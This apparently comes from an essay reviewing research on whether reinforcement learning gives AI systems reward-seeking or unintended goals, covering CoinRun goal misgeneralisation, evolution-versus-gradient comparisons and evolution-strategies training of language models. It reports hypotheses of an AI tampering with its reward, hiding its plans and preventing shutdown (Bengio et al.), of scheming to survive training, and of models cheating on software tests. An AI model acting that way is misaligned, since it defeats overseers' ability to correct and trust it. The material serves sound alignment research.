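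Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 100 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so a designer can't make one problem count more than another by scaling up its rewards. The full method also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it can penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy, often the model as it was before this stage of training. Both measures partly protect the tendencies the model started with.

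The designer influences this process by choosing the starting network, the situations and the scoring program. But the reason for a score has no effect on the update beyond the score itself. For example, if a proof is valid and also sounds confident, a grader that rewards validity and one that rewards confidence will both give it full marks and produce the same update.

### Does training produce a desire for reward?

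Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained by reinforcement learning probably won't end up wanting reward, even if the reward number is all that enters the update. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network computes things about trash, cans and gripping, and the updates build on these computations. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, since its training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If the robot cares about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button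 would make it care about pressing buttons instead of clearing trash.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red thing in the maze, training favours reaching red things exactly as much as it favours getting reward. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. The argument doesn't require training to resemble evolution in any other way.

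Some reinforcement learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner argues that these guarantees assume conditions that real systems don't meet. If the guarantees applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to get it, even if they had never tried it.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect capable systems to seek reward itself. They compare such a system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish from its trainer. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it can simply take the fish. A capable agent could work out that each of its past successes led to a high value at a certain place in a computer's memory. It could then write to that place itself and get the maximum reward at every moment without doing any tasks.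 Bengio and colleagues call this reward tampering, and they think it is the correct way for the agent to generalize from its training. Because people would stop the tampering if they noticed it, the agent would also have reasons to hide its plans and prevent anyone from switching it off. It would not need to have tampered during training if it understood computers and machine learning well enough to predict that tampering would work.

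But the argument is about an agent that is already motivated by reward, and Turner doubts that training would produce one. The bear example doesn't resolve this, because a bear cub likes fish before anyone trains it. Evolution supplied the appetite that the trainer relies on, and a network with random starting parameters has no comparable appetite for a number in memory.

Turner's argument is weaker for some kinds of training. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the system learns how to act without learning a separate model of its environment. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward is designed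 to aim at predicted reward.

Turner also accepts that broad training might favour reward-seeking. If a system trains on both mazes and sonnets, an interest in mazes helps it only with mazes, but an interest in reward helps with both. He had not yet analysed language models, which train on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that this later training could strengthen. Cases of language models cheating on software tests don't resolve the dispute, because a model whose only goal was to make the tests pass would cheat in the same way.

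### Goals that earn the same reward

A reward cannot single out one goal when several lead to the same actions throughout training and so earn the same reward. For example, the fork could have a coin at the end of the right-hand path, and the policy could add up two weights. The first is multiplied by a cue for the coin, which is +1 when the coin is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The second is a bias towards the right, wherever the coin is. During training the coin is always on the right, so every update changes both weights by the same amount. If both start at zero and grow to 2, the agent goes right 98 per cent of the time. If the designer then moves the coin to the left, the weights cancel and the agent goes right half the time.

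Now suppose the coin is harder to see, so its cue is only half as strong. The coin weight grows half as fast and counts half as much in each decision, so the coin ends up with a quarter of the influence of the bias. An agent that has reached the same 98 per cent in training will go right 92 per cent of the time even when the coin is on the left. The reward and the behaviour in training are the same as before, but the agent has a different goal because the coin was harder to see.

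Neither weight contributed to the agent's first right turn, since both were zero. The updates increased them because their cues were present. In November 2022, Turner corrected a related claim in his essay, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. This is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the gradient determines how the network changes. The change often builds on existing computations, but it doesn't have to.

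In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does substantially worse on the intended goal than the best policy for that goal. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Suppose total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. The average reward of a policy that pursues only the proxy is then at most α below the best possible.

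Training rarely finds the best policy. If it accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it can accept one that pursues the proxy perfectly. For example, if one level in a hundred is distinguishing, ignoring the intended goal lowers the expected return by at most 0.01. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Estimating the likelihood requires experiments, because the theorem doesn't cover which policies networks tend to learn.

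### CoinRun

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left, and a coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle in between is fatal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Each level had a coin at its right-hand end, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. This behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random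 seeds. It is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin. In training the coin was next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall or just going right. The experimenters made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, which had learned from the same rewards, gave its highest estimates of future reward when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to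 those estimates. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different proxies. Someone who correctly predicted that the agent would ignore the coin would still have had to guess which proxy would control its behaviour.

The failure rate is hard to measure because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles could explain the small difference. They also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind it.

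Since then, researchers have found several ways to reduce the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level when the training coins were spread over just the rightmost 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward and generate two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. When a person told it which was right, it got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. Without that help, it tried to satisfy both hypotheses and got the coin in 65.42 per cent. The team, which included researchers from the company Aligned AI, tested this proprietary method on a single game.

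The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun does not hold for every task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse on three maze tasks. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. In two of the tasks, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals required different behaviour in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third, about 1 per cent of such levels was enough to prevent this.

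They also tried training methods based on regret, which is the difference between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score there. A program looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so it gets more of those levels. In the corner task, all of these methods produced the intended goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than standard training on one task.

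This supports the view that developers can plan goals, because they don't have to guess the proxy beforehand for the method to work. But the training program has to be able to reach situations in which the two goals lead to different actions, and the reward has to be correct in those situations. In a game, anyone can move the coin and check whether the agent gets it. When the reward comes from users, it is much harder to separate helping them from getting them to say they were helped.

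### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris, whose behavioural selection model comes from the AI safety group Redwood Research, address the more complicated case of large AI systems, where a great many motivations might fit the training. They count motivations among the cognitive patterns that training strengthens or weakens, and they show how a pattern gains influence in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simplified version of its main path is:

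influence of the pattern → the system's actions → results of the task → reward → more influence for the pattern → influence once the system is in use → long-term effects on the world

How well a motivation will do in training depends on whether pursuing its object also leads to selection, which can be judged by finding that object in the diagram. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that can do as well as possible. The table lists these and the motivation the developers intended, with a coding agent as the example.

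| Motivation | What the system pursues | Why it earns reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something closely tied to being selected | High-scoring behaviour is the aim, or the direct means to it |
| Scheming | A long-term outcome that comes after selection | The system needs to do well in training to keep its influence |
| A kludge | A mixture of aims and habits, each active in certain contexts | Together they happen to produce high-scoring behaviour |
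| The intended one | Code that does what the user needs | It scores well wherever the reward is accurate |

The intended motivation has a disadvantage if the reward contains mistakes. Suppose an agent trains on 100 coding tasks, three of which have faulty tests that only a cheat can pass. An agent that cares only about good code passes 97. An agent that wants reward can pass all 100, and so can one that wants to survive training to carry out a later plan. An agent with a kludge of motivations, combining a real concern for good code with a habit of cheating on tests of that type, might also pass all 100. Training will tend to favour all three of these motivations over the intended one.

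When several motivations score equally well, reward can't determine which one the network learns. That depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call the prior, meaning how readily the network forms each motivation regardless of how well it scores. Similarly, in the replicator equation, selection doesn't change the relative shares of two types with equal fitness.

People disagree about the prior. Some argue that schemers are likely because almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so there are far more ways to be a schemer than to be a reward-seeker. But a schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, which takes reasoning that a simple habit doesn't need. Training on human text gives a model many ordinary human motives to begin with, which could make a kludge more likely. These considerations are hard to weigh against one another, and we can infer little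 from the number of possible goals of a given type unless we also know how easily networks learn each of them.

The model is most useful for conditional forecasts. If a motivation regularly earns less reward than an available alternative, it should lose influence. If cheating earns more reward in training, patterns that lead to cheating should gain influence, whatever the developers intended. But an agent that never tries to cheat can't earn reward for cheating, so a less successful motivation may survive because the system never tried anything better. Without a measurement of the prior, the model can't predict which of several equally successful motivations a particular network will have, or what the network will do when those motivations favor different actions.

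### Measuring what a network tends to learn

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) attempted such a measurement with small networks. The researchers trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals in training.

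The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, even though the reward in training did not cover such choices. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the researchers used some of an agent's choices to give every object a score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences generally depended more on shape than on colour.

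Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences gives each feature a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal raises the weights until the goal's value reaches a fixed ceiling. If the network learns all features equally easily, the weights after a stage of training are approximately

$$w = w_0 + \frac{c - \phi\cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

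Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the vector of weights before that stage, φ records which features the goal has (1 for present and 0 for absent), and *c* is the ceiling. The product φ·*w*<sub>0</sub> is the value the goal already has from earlier training, so the formula distributes only the difference between that value and the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 4 and an agent trains first on a red cross. Red and cross each get a weight of 2. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 2 of the 4, and the other 2 are split equally, so red rises to 3 and ring gets only 1. The agent ends up valuing crosses more than rings, although rings were part of its most recent goal. Reversing the order of the stages reverses this preference. In the real agents, early preferences also generally persisted, and a feature that an agent already valued slowed its learning of new ones.

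The full method also estimates how easily the network learns each feature and how much training on one affects the others. It predicted preferences better than several simpler versions. Even when the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it could predict the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

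The method does forecast from training history, but it first has to learn the network's tendencies from other agents' choices, and those tendencies may not carry over to another type of network or task. When Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their experiment can't show how often identical training would produce the same preferences.

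## Whether selection and gradient training follow the same path

Natural selection keeps some random changes and discards others, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would help most and makes it. But when each change is small, selection also follows the gradient on average. This similarity matters because, if the two methods produced different results, the arbitrariness of evolved drives might come from evolution's random search, and developers who use gradients would have less to worry about.

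### Why selection follows the gradient

Let *x* be a list of numbers that describes an organism or a network, and let *f*(*x*) be its score, such as its expected number of offspring. Suppose it produces many copies, each with a small random change ε. The entries of ε are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Over such a short distance the score changes almost in a straight line:

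$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

Now multiply each copy's change by its score and average over all the copies:

$$E[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)] \approx f(x)\,E[\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon\,(\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x))] = \sigma^2\,\nabla f(x)$$

The first term is zero because the changes average to zero. In the second, the products of different entries also average to zero, which leaves the variance times the slope in each direction. The score-weighted average of the noise is therefore proportional to the gradient. If copies leave offspring in proportion to their scores, the population's average shifts by this amount divided by the average score, or about σ²∇*f*(*x*)/*f*(*x*).

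For example, let *x* be a squirrel's urge to hoard and *y* its tendency to fatten, with the invented score *f* = 10 + 4*x* + 2*y* − *x*² − *y*². At *x* = *y* = 0, the slope is 4 for hoarding and 2 for fattening. Four mutants each differ slightly in one trait:

| Change in hoarding | Change in fattening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0 | 10.39 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 9.59 |
| 0 | +0.1 | 10.19 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 9.79 |

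The score-weighted average change is 0.0020 in hoarding and 0.0010 in fattening, the same two-to-one ratio as the slopes. The population's average changed in both traits even though no single mutant changed both.

With only two traits, a handful of mutants is enough to estimate the gradient. In a network with a billion parameters, only about one part in 32,000 of a typical random change lies along the gradient, so it takes an enormous number of trials for the rest of the change to average out. The rest also makes parameters drift in directions that don't affect the score, as happens under evolution strategies. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* describes backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing a network's gradient, as a vastly more efficient way to calculate the same update.

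In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues derived a similar result for a single network rather than a population. Their procedure adds random noise to every parameter and keeps the change if the network's error falls. If the error rises, the procedure may still keep the change, but is less likely to do so the larger the rise. When the changes are very small, the parameters follow gradient descent plus random noise.

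One test used both mutation and gradient descent to train a network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 100 mutated networks was essentially the same as the network that gradient descent produced, though individual runs fell on either side of it. In another test, the mutation procedure accepted harmful mutations more readily. Single runs then looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs approximately followed it.

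But a species evolves only once, and its path can be far from the average. The average may not even be a possible outcome. If half the squirrel lineages evolve only hoarding and the other half only fattening, the average is some of both, even though no squirrel does both.

### When variation is scarce

The derivation also assumes that every trait varies equally. Real traits don't, and some vary together. The biologist Russell Lande published the standard equation for this in 1979:

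$$\Delta \bar z = G\beta$$

The left side is the change in the population's average traits over one generation. The selection gradient β is the slope of log fitness with respect to each trait. *G* is a matrix of heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. The earlier derivation covers the case where *G* has σ² along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

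In the squirrel example, β is 0.4 for hoarding and 0.2 for fattening. The response depends on *G*:

| Heritable variation | Change in hoarding | Change in fattening |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of 0.005 in both traits | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Only 0.0005 in hoarding | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| 0.005 in both, with a covariance of −0.004 | 0.0012 | −0.0006 |

When there is little variation in hoarding, the population mostly evolves to store more fat, even though selection for hoarding is twice as strong. In the last row, squirrels that inherit a strong urge to hoard also tend to inherit less fat. The increase in hoarding then reduces fat, although selection favours both.

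Scarce variation also changes the order in which drives appear. The best squirrel in this example has *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. With equal variation, the two traits advance together. If hoarding has a tenth of the variation and *G* stays constant, hoarding has covered only 7 per cent of the distance to its best level when fattening is halfway to its own. By the time hoarding is halfway, fattening is 99.9 per cent complete. The population still ends up in the same place, because there is only one peak and nothing else changes along the way.

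The endpoint can change too if either drive can substitute for the other. Suppose that only the total reserve of food counts, so that *f* = 10 + 4(*x* + *y*) − (*x* + *y*)². Fitness is then highest for any mixture that adds up to 2. Starting from zero, a population with equal variation in both drives ends with 1 of each. If hoarding has a tenth as much variation as fattening, the population ends with 0.18 of hoarding and 1.82 of fattening, and its fitness is the same. Someone who knew the criterion could predict the total, but would also need *G* to predict the strength of each drive.

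Gradient descent has an equivalent of *G*. Whitelam and colleagues found that when mutations are larger for some parameters than others, each parameter's average step is proportional to the variance of its mutations. This is Lande's equation for traits that vary independently. The learning rate has the same role in ordinary gradient training. A developer can read it from the code, whereas a biologist has to estimate *G* by comparing relatives.

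That is less of an advantage than it would be if parameters were goals, because developers want to predict behaviour, and the same change in parameters changes some behaviours more than others. In the earlier example of a coin at a fork, making the coin half as visible cut its influence to a quarter. That quarter is in effect an entry in *G*. Nobody can read such entries off the code for a large network.

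### Sourbut's proof and nostalgebraist's objections

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued more strongly that natural selection is, under certain assumptions, mathematically equivalent to a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the usual version of gradient descent, and it estimates the gradient from random batches of training examples.

In Sourbut's simplest model, a parent has two offspring, an exact clone and a mutant. One of them becomes the next parent, and the mutant's chances rise with its fitness advantage. Mutations are infinitesimally small and equally likely in every direction, and the fitness function never changes. Sourbut showed that the average step then points exactly along the gradient. He extended the result to a population in which each mutation either takes over or vanishes before the next one arises. A further version has many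 mutations spreading at once, with organisms exchanging genes freely enough for each mutation to succeed or fail on its own.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist's first objection to the word "equivalent" was that the noise differs. In SGD, noise comes from which examples happen to be in a batch, so if the same examples push two parameters up, the noise in those parameters is correlated. In Sourbut's model, it is unrelated. Sourbut replied that a more detailed model, in which organisms face a random sample of environments, would produce such correlations, and that geneticists find them in real populations. Lande's equation supports the claim about real populations, since the covariances in *G* describe traits that change together. But those covariances reflect how traits are inherited, whereas the correlations in SGD come from the data, so there's no reason to expect the same pattern.

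Another objection concerned the learning rate, which the developer sets in plain SGD but which depends on the steepness of the slope in Sourbut's model. nostalgebraist asked when, if ever, it would be constant. In Whitelam and colleagues' derivation, the learning rate is constant if the procedure sometimes accepts harmful mutations, by the rule they used. If it rejects every harmful mutation, the average step is about the same length on a steep slope as on a gentle one.

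The objection about tiny steps is harder to answer. Suppose an organism scores 10. A mutation of 0.1 to the left raises its score to 10.1, and one of 0.1 to the right lowers it to 9.9. Two units to the right there is a peak with a score of 20, and two units to the left the score is 10. If mutations have size 0.1, selection moves the average to the left, as the gradient does. If they have size 2, it moves the average 0.67 to the right. A gradient step of any size goes left, because its direction depends only on the slope at the starting point, whereas the effect of selection with large mutations depends on scores farther away. Real SGD also works well with fairly large steps, so the proof describes neither process as it usually runs.

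nostalgebraist also thought the result was close to inevitable. Everything in the model is symmetrical except the fitness function, so when steps are tiny the gradient is the only thing that could give them a direction. By that standard, almost any method that works from scores or slopes counts as gradient descent.

Sourbut accepted that he had not matched the noise distribution and had paid little attention to step size. He now places his models in a broad family of gradient methods that includes Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adjusts the step for each parameter. He doubts that the differences within this family affect the conclusions people want to draw. nostalgebraist replied that this depends on the conclusion, and that Adam and SGD can find solutions with different characteristics. This matters for forecasting goals because, when several goals earn the same reward, small differences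 between search methods could determine which one a network learns.

### What the models leave out

Sourbut lists many features of real evolution that his models omit, including speciation, learning within a lifetime, sexual selection and culture. The models also leave out conflict within the genome, where a piece of DNA spreads by copying itself or by getting into more than its share of eggs and sperm, even when this harms the organism. He doesn't expect speciation to matter for predicting what AI systems will be like.

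He is more concerned about his assumption of a fixed fitness function, because in nature an organism's fitness depends on what others are doing. When most squirrels hoard, a squirrel that steals from their stores does well. As thieves multiply, hoarding becomes less worthwhile, and then so does stealing. The population may settle on a mixture of hoarders and thieves, or their numbers may keep rising and falling. Because the fitness function changes with the population, someone who measured its slope today could not simply follow it to predict which drive would win.

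The closest equivalent in machine learning is self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Sourbut suggests that natural selection resembles SGD over short distances but self-play among a population over long ones. A fixed set of software tests doesn't change as the system improves, so in this respect the results of training against it should be easier to forecast than the results of evolution, whatever the update rule.

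Many people use the comparison to argue that selecting for individuals that achieve X doesn't necessarily produce individuals that want X. Sourbut says his proof perhaps strengthens this argument, though he never thought it needed strengthening. The argument would hold even if he were wrong about the equivalence, because both processes respond to motives only through behaviour. In the example of the two food reserves, neither process would favour one mixture over another. Turner's example of the red square in the maze supports the same point without any evolutionary mathematics.

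The use of gradients doesn't by itself rule out unintended goals, but Sourbut's result doesn't imply that trained systems will have goals as strange as evolved ones. He thinks evolution is a reasonable starting point for broad expectations about AI, but that direct evidence about a particular system should easily outweigh it.

### Finding networks without gradients

Another approach is to study the possible end results of the search instead of its path. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours have vastly more settings than others. If one behaviour accounts for nearly all the settings that fit the training data, almost any search method should find it.

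Experimenters can test this by comparing trained networks with networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, starting from different random parameters each time. Each run used the same 10,000 images and stopped when the network classified them all correctly. The researchers then recorded each trained network's answers on 100 other images and treated each pattern of answers as a different function. About 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> patterns are possible, and a network of this size could learn any of them.

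Drawing random parameters until a network classified 10,000 images correctly would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. They drew a million samples from it and compared them with the results of SGD. Only a few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the outcomes for each method, and these functions were the same for both. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws.

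The common functions were also accurate. More than half of all possible patterns get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, but the trained networks got an average of 1.88 wrong and the random ones 1.61. Simple functions, in which similar images usually get the same answer, were far more likely than complicated ones. The two methods also agreed fairly well on film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards accurate, simple functions comes mainly from the network's design and exists before training starts.

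Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the training settings. In one comparison, they tested a standard approximation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. About a third of the outcomes of ordinary SGD were functions that this approximation never found. They suspect that the tiny steps may be responsible. If so, in the limit where selection and gradient descent coincide, gradient descent behaves differently from the version people use.

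Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, used a cruder method that needed no such approximation. Their guess-and-check program draws random parameters for the whole network until one set classifies every training example correctly. They found that, with very little training data, this program and other methods without gradients produced networks about as accurate on new examples as those from SGD. The researchers also made networks that fit the training data but failed on new examples, by training them to get certain test examples wrong. SGD did not normally produce such networks.

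The experiments had to use small datasets because guessing networks at random soon becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network has an even chance of classifying each example correctly, it takes about 1,000 guesses to fit ten examples and about 10<sup>30</sup> to fit a hundred. So the results can't be used to predict what guessing would find in a task as large as training a language model.

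*Neural Redshift* (2024) reinterprets this experiment. Guessing still worked when the researchers changed the formula for the network's error, but it stopped working when they replaced the usual type of network with one designed to have no preference for simple functions. This is good evidence that the usual network's preference came from how its parameters produce behaviour. The result therefore depends on the network's design and may not carry over to other kinds of system.

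Biologists have found a similar bias in evolution. In *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution* (2022), Iain Johnston and colleagues argue that so many biological structures are symmetrical partly because symmetry is easy to produce by chance, apart from any benefit it brings. A symmetrical structure needs fewer instructions because the same part can be repeated, so many more genomes encode it and random mutations produce it more often. The researchers found the predicted bias towards simple forms in protein complexes, in the folded shapes of RNA molecules and in a model of a gene network.

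Lande's equation describes variation that a population already has. Johnston and colleagues add an explanation of why some kinds of variation arise much more often than others. A fixation probability is the chance that a new drive will spread through the population. Even when that probability is high, the drive will rarely spread if mutations almost never produce it.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

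Researchers still disagree about how much of the preference for simple functions comes from the network and how much from gradient descent. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, strengthened the case for the network with a proof. They consider a large network whose parameters someone has chosen uniformly at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could also explain the data, the random choice will probably give accurate predictions on new examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its chance of a wrong prediction is at most about

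$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

Here *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network, *W* and *D* are those of the large one, and *n* is the number of training examples. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its parameter count but only doubles this bound.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. Some units of the large network copy the small network's calculation, and the others always output zero. The weights applied to those zero outputs can take any value without changing the result, so an enormous volume of settings behaves like the small network. Once there are enough training examples, this volume far exceeds the volume of settings that fit the examples but predict badly.

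Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. The random network has to fit the mistakes, but it can still agree with the truth on most new examples if mistakes are rare enough. This is mildly encouraging for developers whose rewards contain errors, because a network could in principle learn the exceptions without changing its general rule. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, so the mistakes may follow a pattern. But it weakens as mistakes become more common, because wrong labels add a term to the bound that grows with their share of the training data multiplied by the width of the large network. Leaving out constants again, the bound guarantees nothing for a network 1,000 units wide once one label in a thousand is wrong.

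Nobody trains networks by choosing them at random, and there is evidence that gradient descent contributes something of its own. Peleg and Hein (2024) found cases in which making a network wider improved the results of stochastic gradient descent but not those of random selection. Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified problem in which a series of matrices has to reproduce a target matrix. They proved that random selection, or "guess-and-check", gets worse as the matrices get wider, to the point where gradient descent does better. Guess-and-check improves, though, as the series gets longer.

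A small network's design clearly explains much of what it learns, and it would do so under selection as well as gradient descent. For large language models, it is unknown how much of what they learn is due to their design and how much to the search method.

### Functions and goals

None of these experiments measured goals. Mingard and colleagues define a function as a network's set of answers on 100 test images of the same kind as the training images. By this definition, two CoinRun agents tested on 100 ordinary levels would have the same function even if one pursued the coin and the other only ran right.

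The same method could measure goals if researchers recorded behaviour where the candidate goals conflict. They could collect many agents that succeed on the ordinary levels, some found by gradient training and others by random sampling, then move the coin and compare the proportion of each group that still pursues it. If the proportions matched, the search method would matter little for that choice of goal. Agreement on ordinary levels can't establish this because agents with different goals can behave alike there, just as Lenski's bacteria could have nearly equal fitness on glucose and still differ on other foods.

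Reinforcement learning also differs from training on a fixed set of images because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets and therefore what it can earn reward for. Two search methods that would choose the same function from the same data might explore differently and end up with different data.

If the bias toward simplicity does extend to goals, it could make goals easier to predict, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better. Running right is arguably simpler than finding a coin, since an agent can do it without knowing what a coin looks like. But what counts as simple depends on the network. A forecaster who knew only that networks are biased toward simple goals could not have predicted whether the maze agents described earlier would rely more on colour or on shape.

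## Experiments that change only the search method

Since 2025, several research groups have trained the same language model on the same reward, once with evolution strategies (ES) and once with GRPO. If the search method has much influence on what a network learns, the two trained models should differ even when they earn the same reward.

ES is closer to natural selection than GRPO is because its variation is undirected, but it still differs greatly from evolution. People choose the reward, and the language models had already gained nearly all their knowledge through gradient descent before ES began. These experiments therefore show what undirected variation does in the last, fairly short stage of training.

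### How evolution strategies work

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe the version that later language-model studies build on. Each round has four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the network and add a little random noise to every parameter of each copy.
2. Give every copy the same tasks and record its reward.
3. Rescale the rewards so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.
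4. Multiply each copy's noise by its rescaled reward, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original network. Then discard the copies.

In symbols, with ε<sub>*n*</sub> for the noise in copy *n* and *z*<sub>*n*</sub> for its rescaled reward,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

The rescaling resembles GRPO's, but ES compares several networks rather than several answers from one network. In Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, each copy always picks its most probable next word, so any difference in reward comes from the parameters, though the method doesn't identify which ones.

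Suppose four copies earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which rescale to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the noise in some parameter was −1.0 in the worst copy and +0.8 in the best, the average of rescaled reward times noise across the four copies is 0.64, and with α = 0.0005 the parameter rises by 0.0003. It rises by that amount whether or not the noise helped the best copy, much as a useless mutation can spread because a successful animal carries it.

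When the noise is tiny, the average step follows the gradient, as in the example of the hoarding and fattening squirrels. With larger noise, ES also changes what training maximizes. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the objective as the expected reward of the noisy copies, rather than the reward of the original network. Suppose one setting of the parameters earns 10 but falls to 4 with a little noise, and another earns 8 with or without it. ES favours the second, although the first earns more without noise. So these experiments change the objective as well as the search method, which may matter for reward hacking.

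Most researchers had assumed that ES could not work on large language models. Earlier projects used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for networks with billions. With so few copies, almost all of each step is noise. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) calculate in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that, if the reward changes linearly with the parameters, 30 copies and 4 billion parameters put less than one part in 100 million of the step's squared length along the gradient. ES can still learn if the rest of the step hardly affects the reward.

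### Similar scores

Qiu and colleagues reported that ES clearly beat reinforcement learning at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ES reached 37.3 per cent accuracy and their better implementation of GRPO reached 27.8. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got 53.0 per cent with ES and 56.4 with GRPO with the same model and puzzle, so accuracy differed more between the teams than between the methods.

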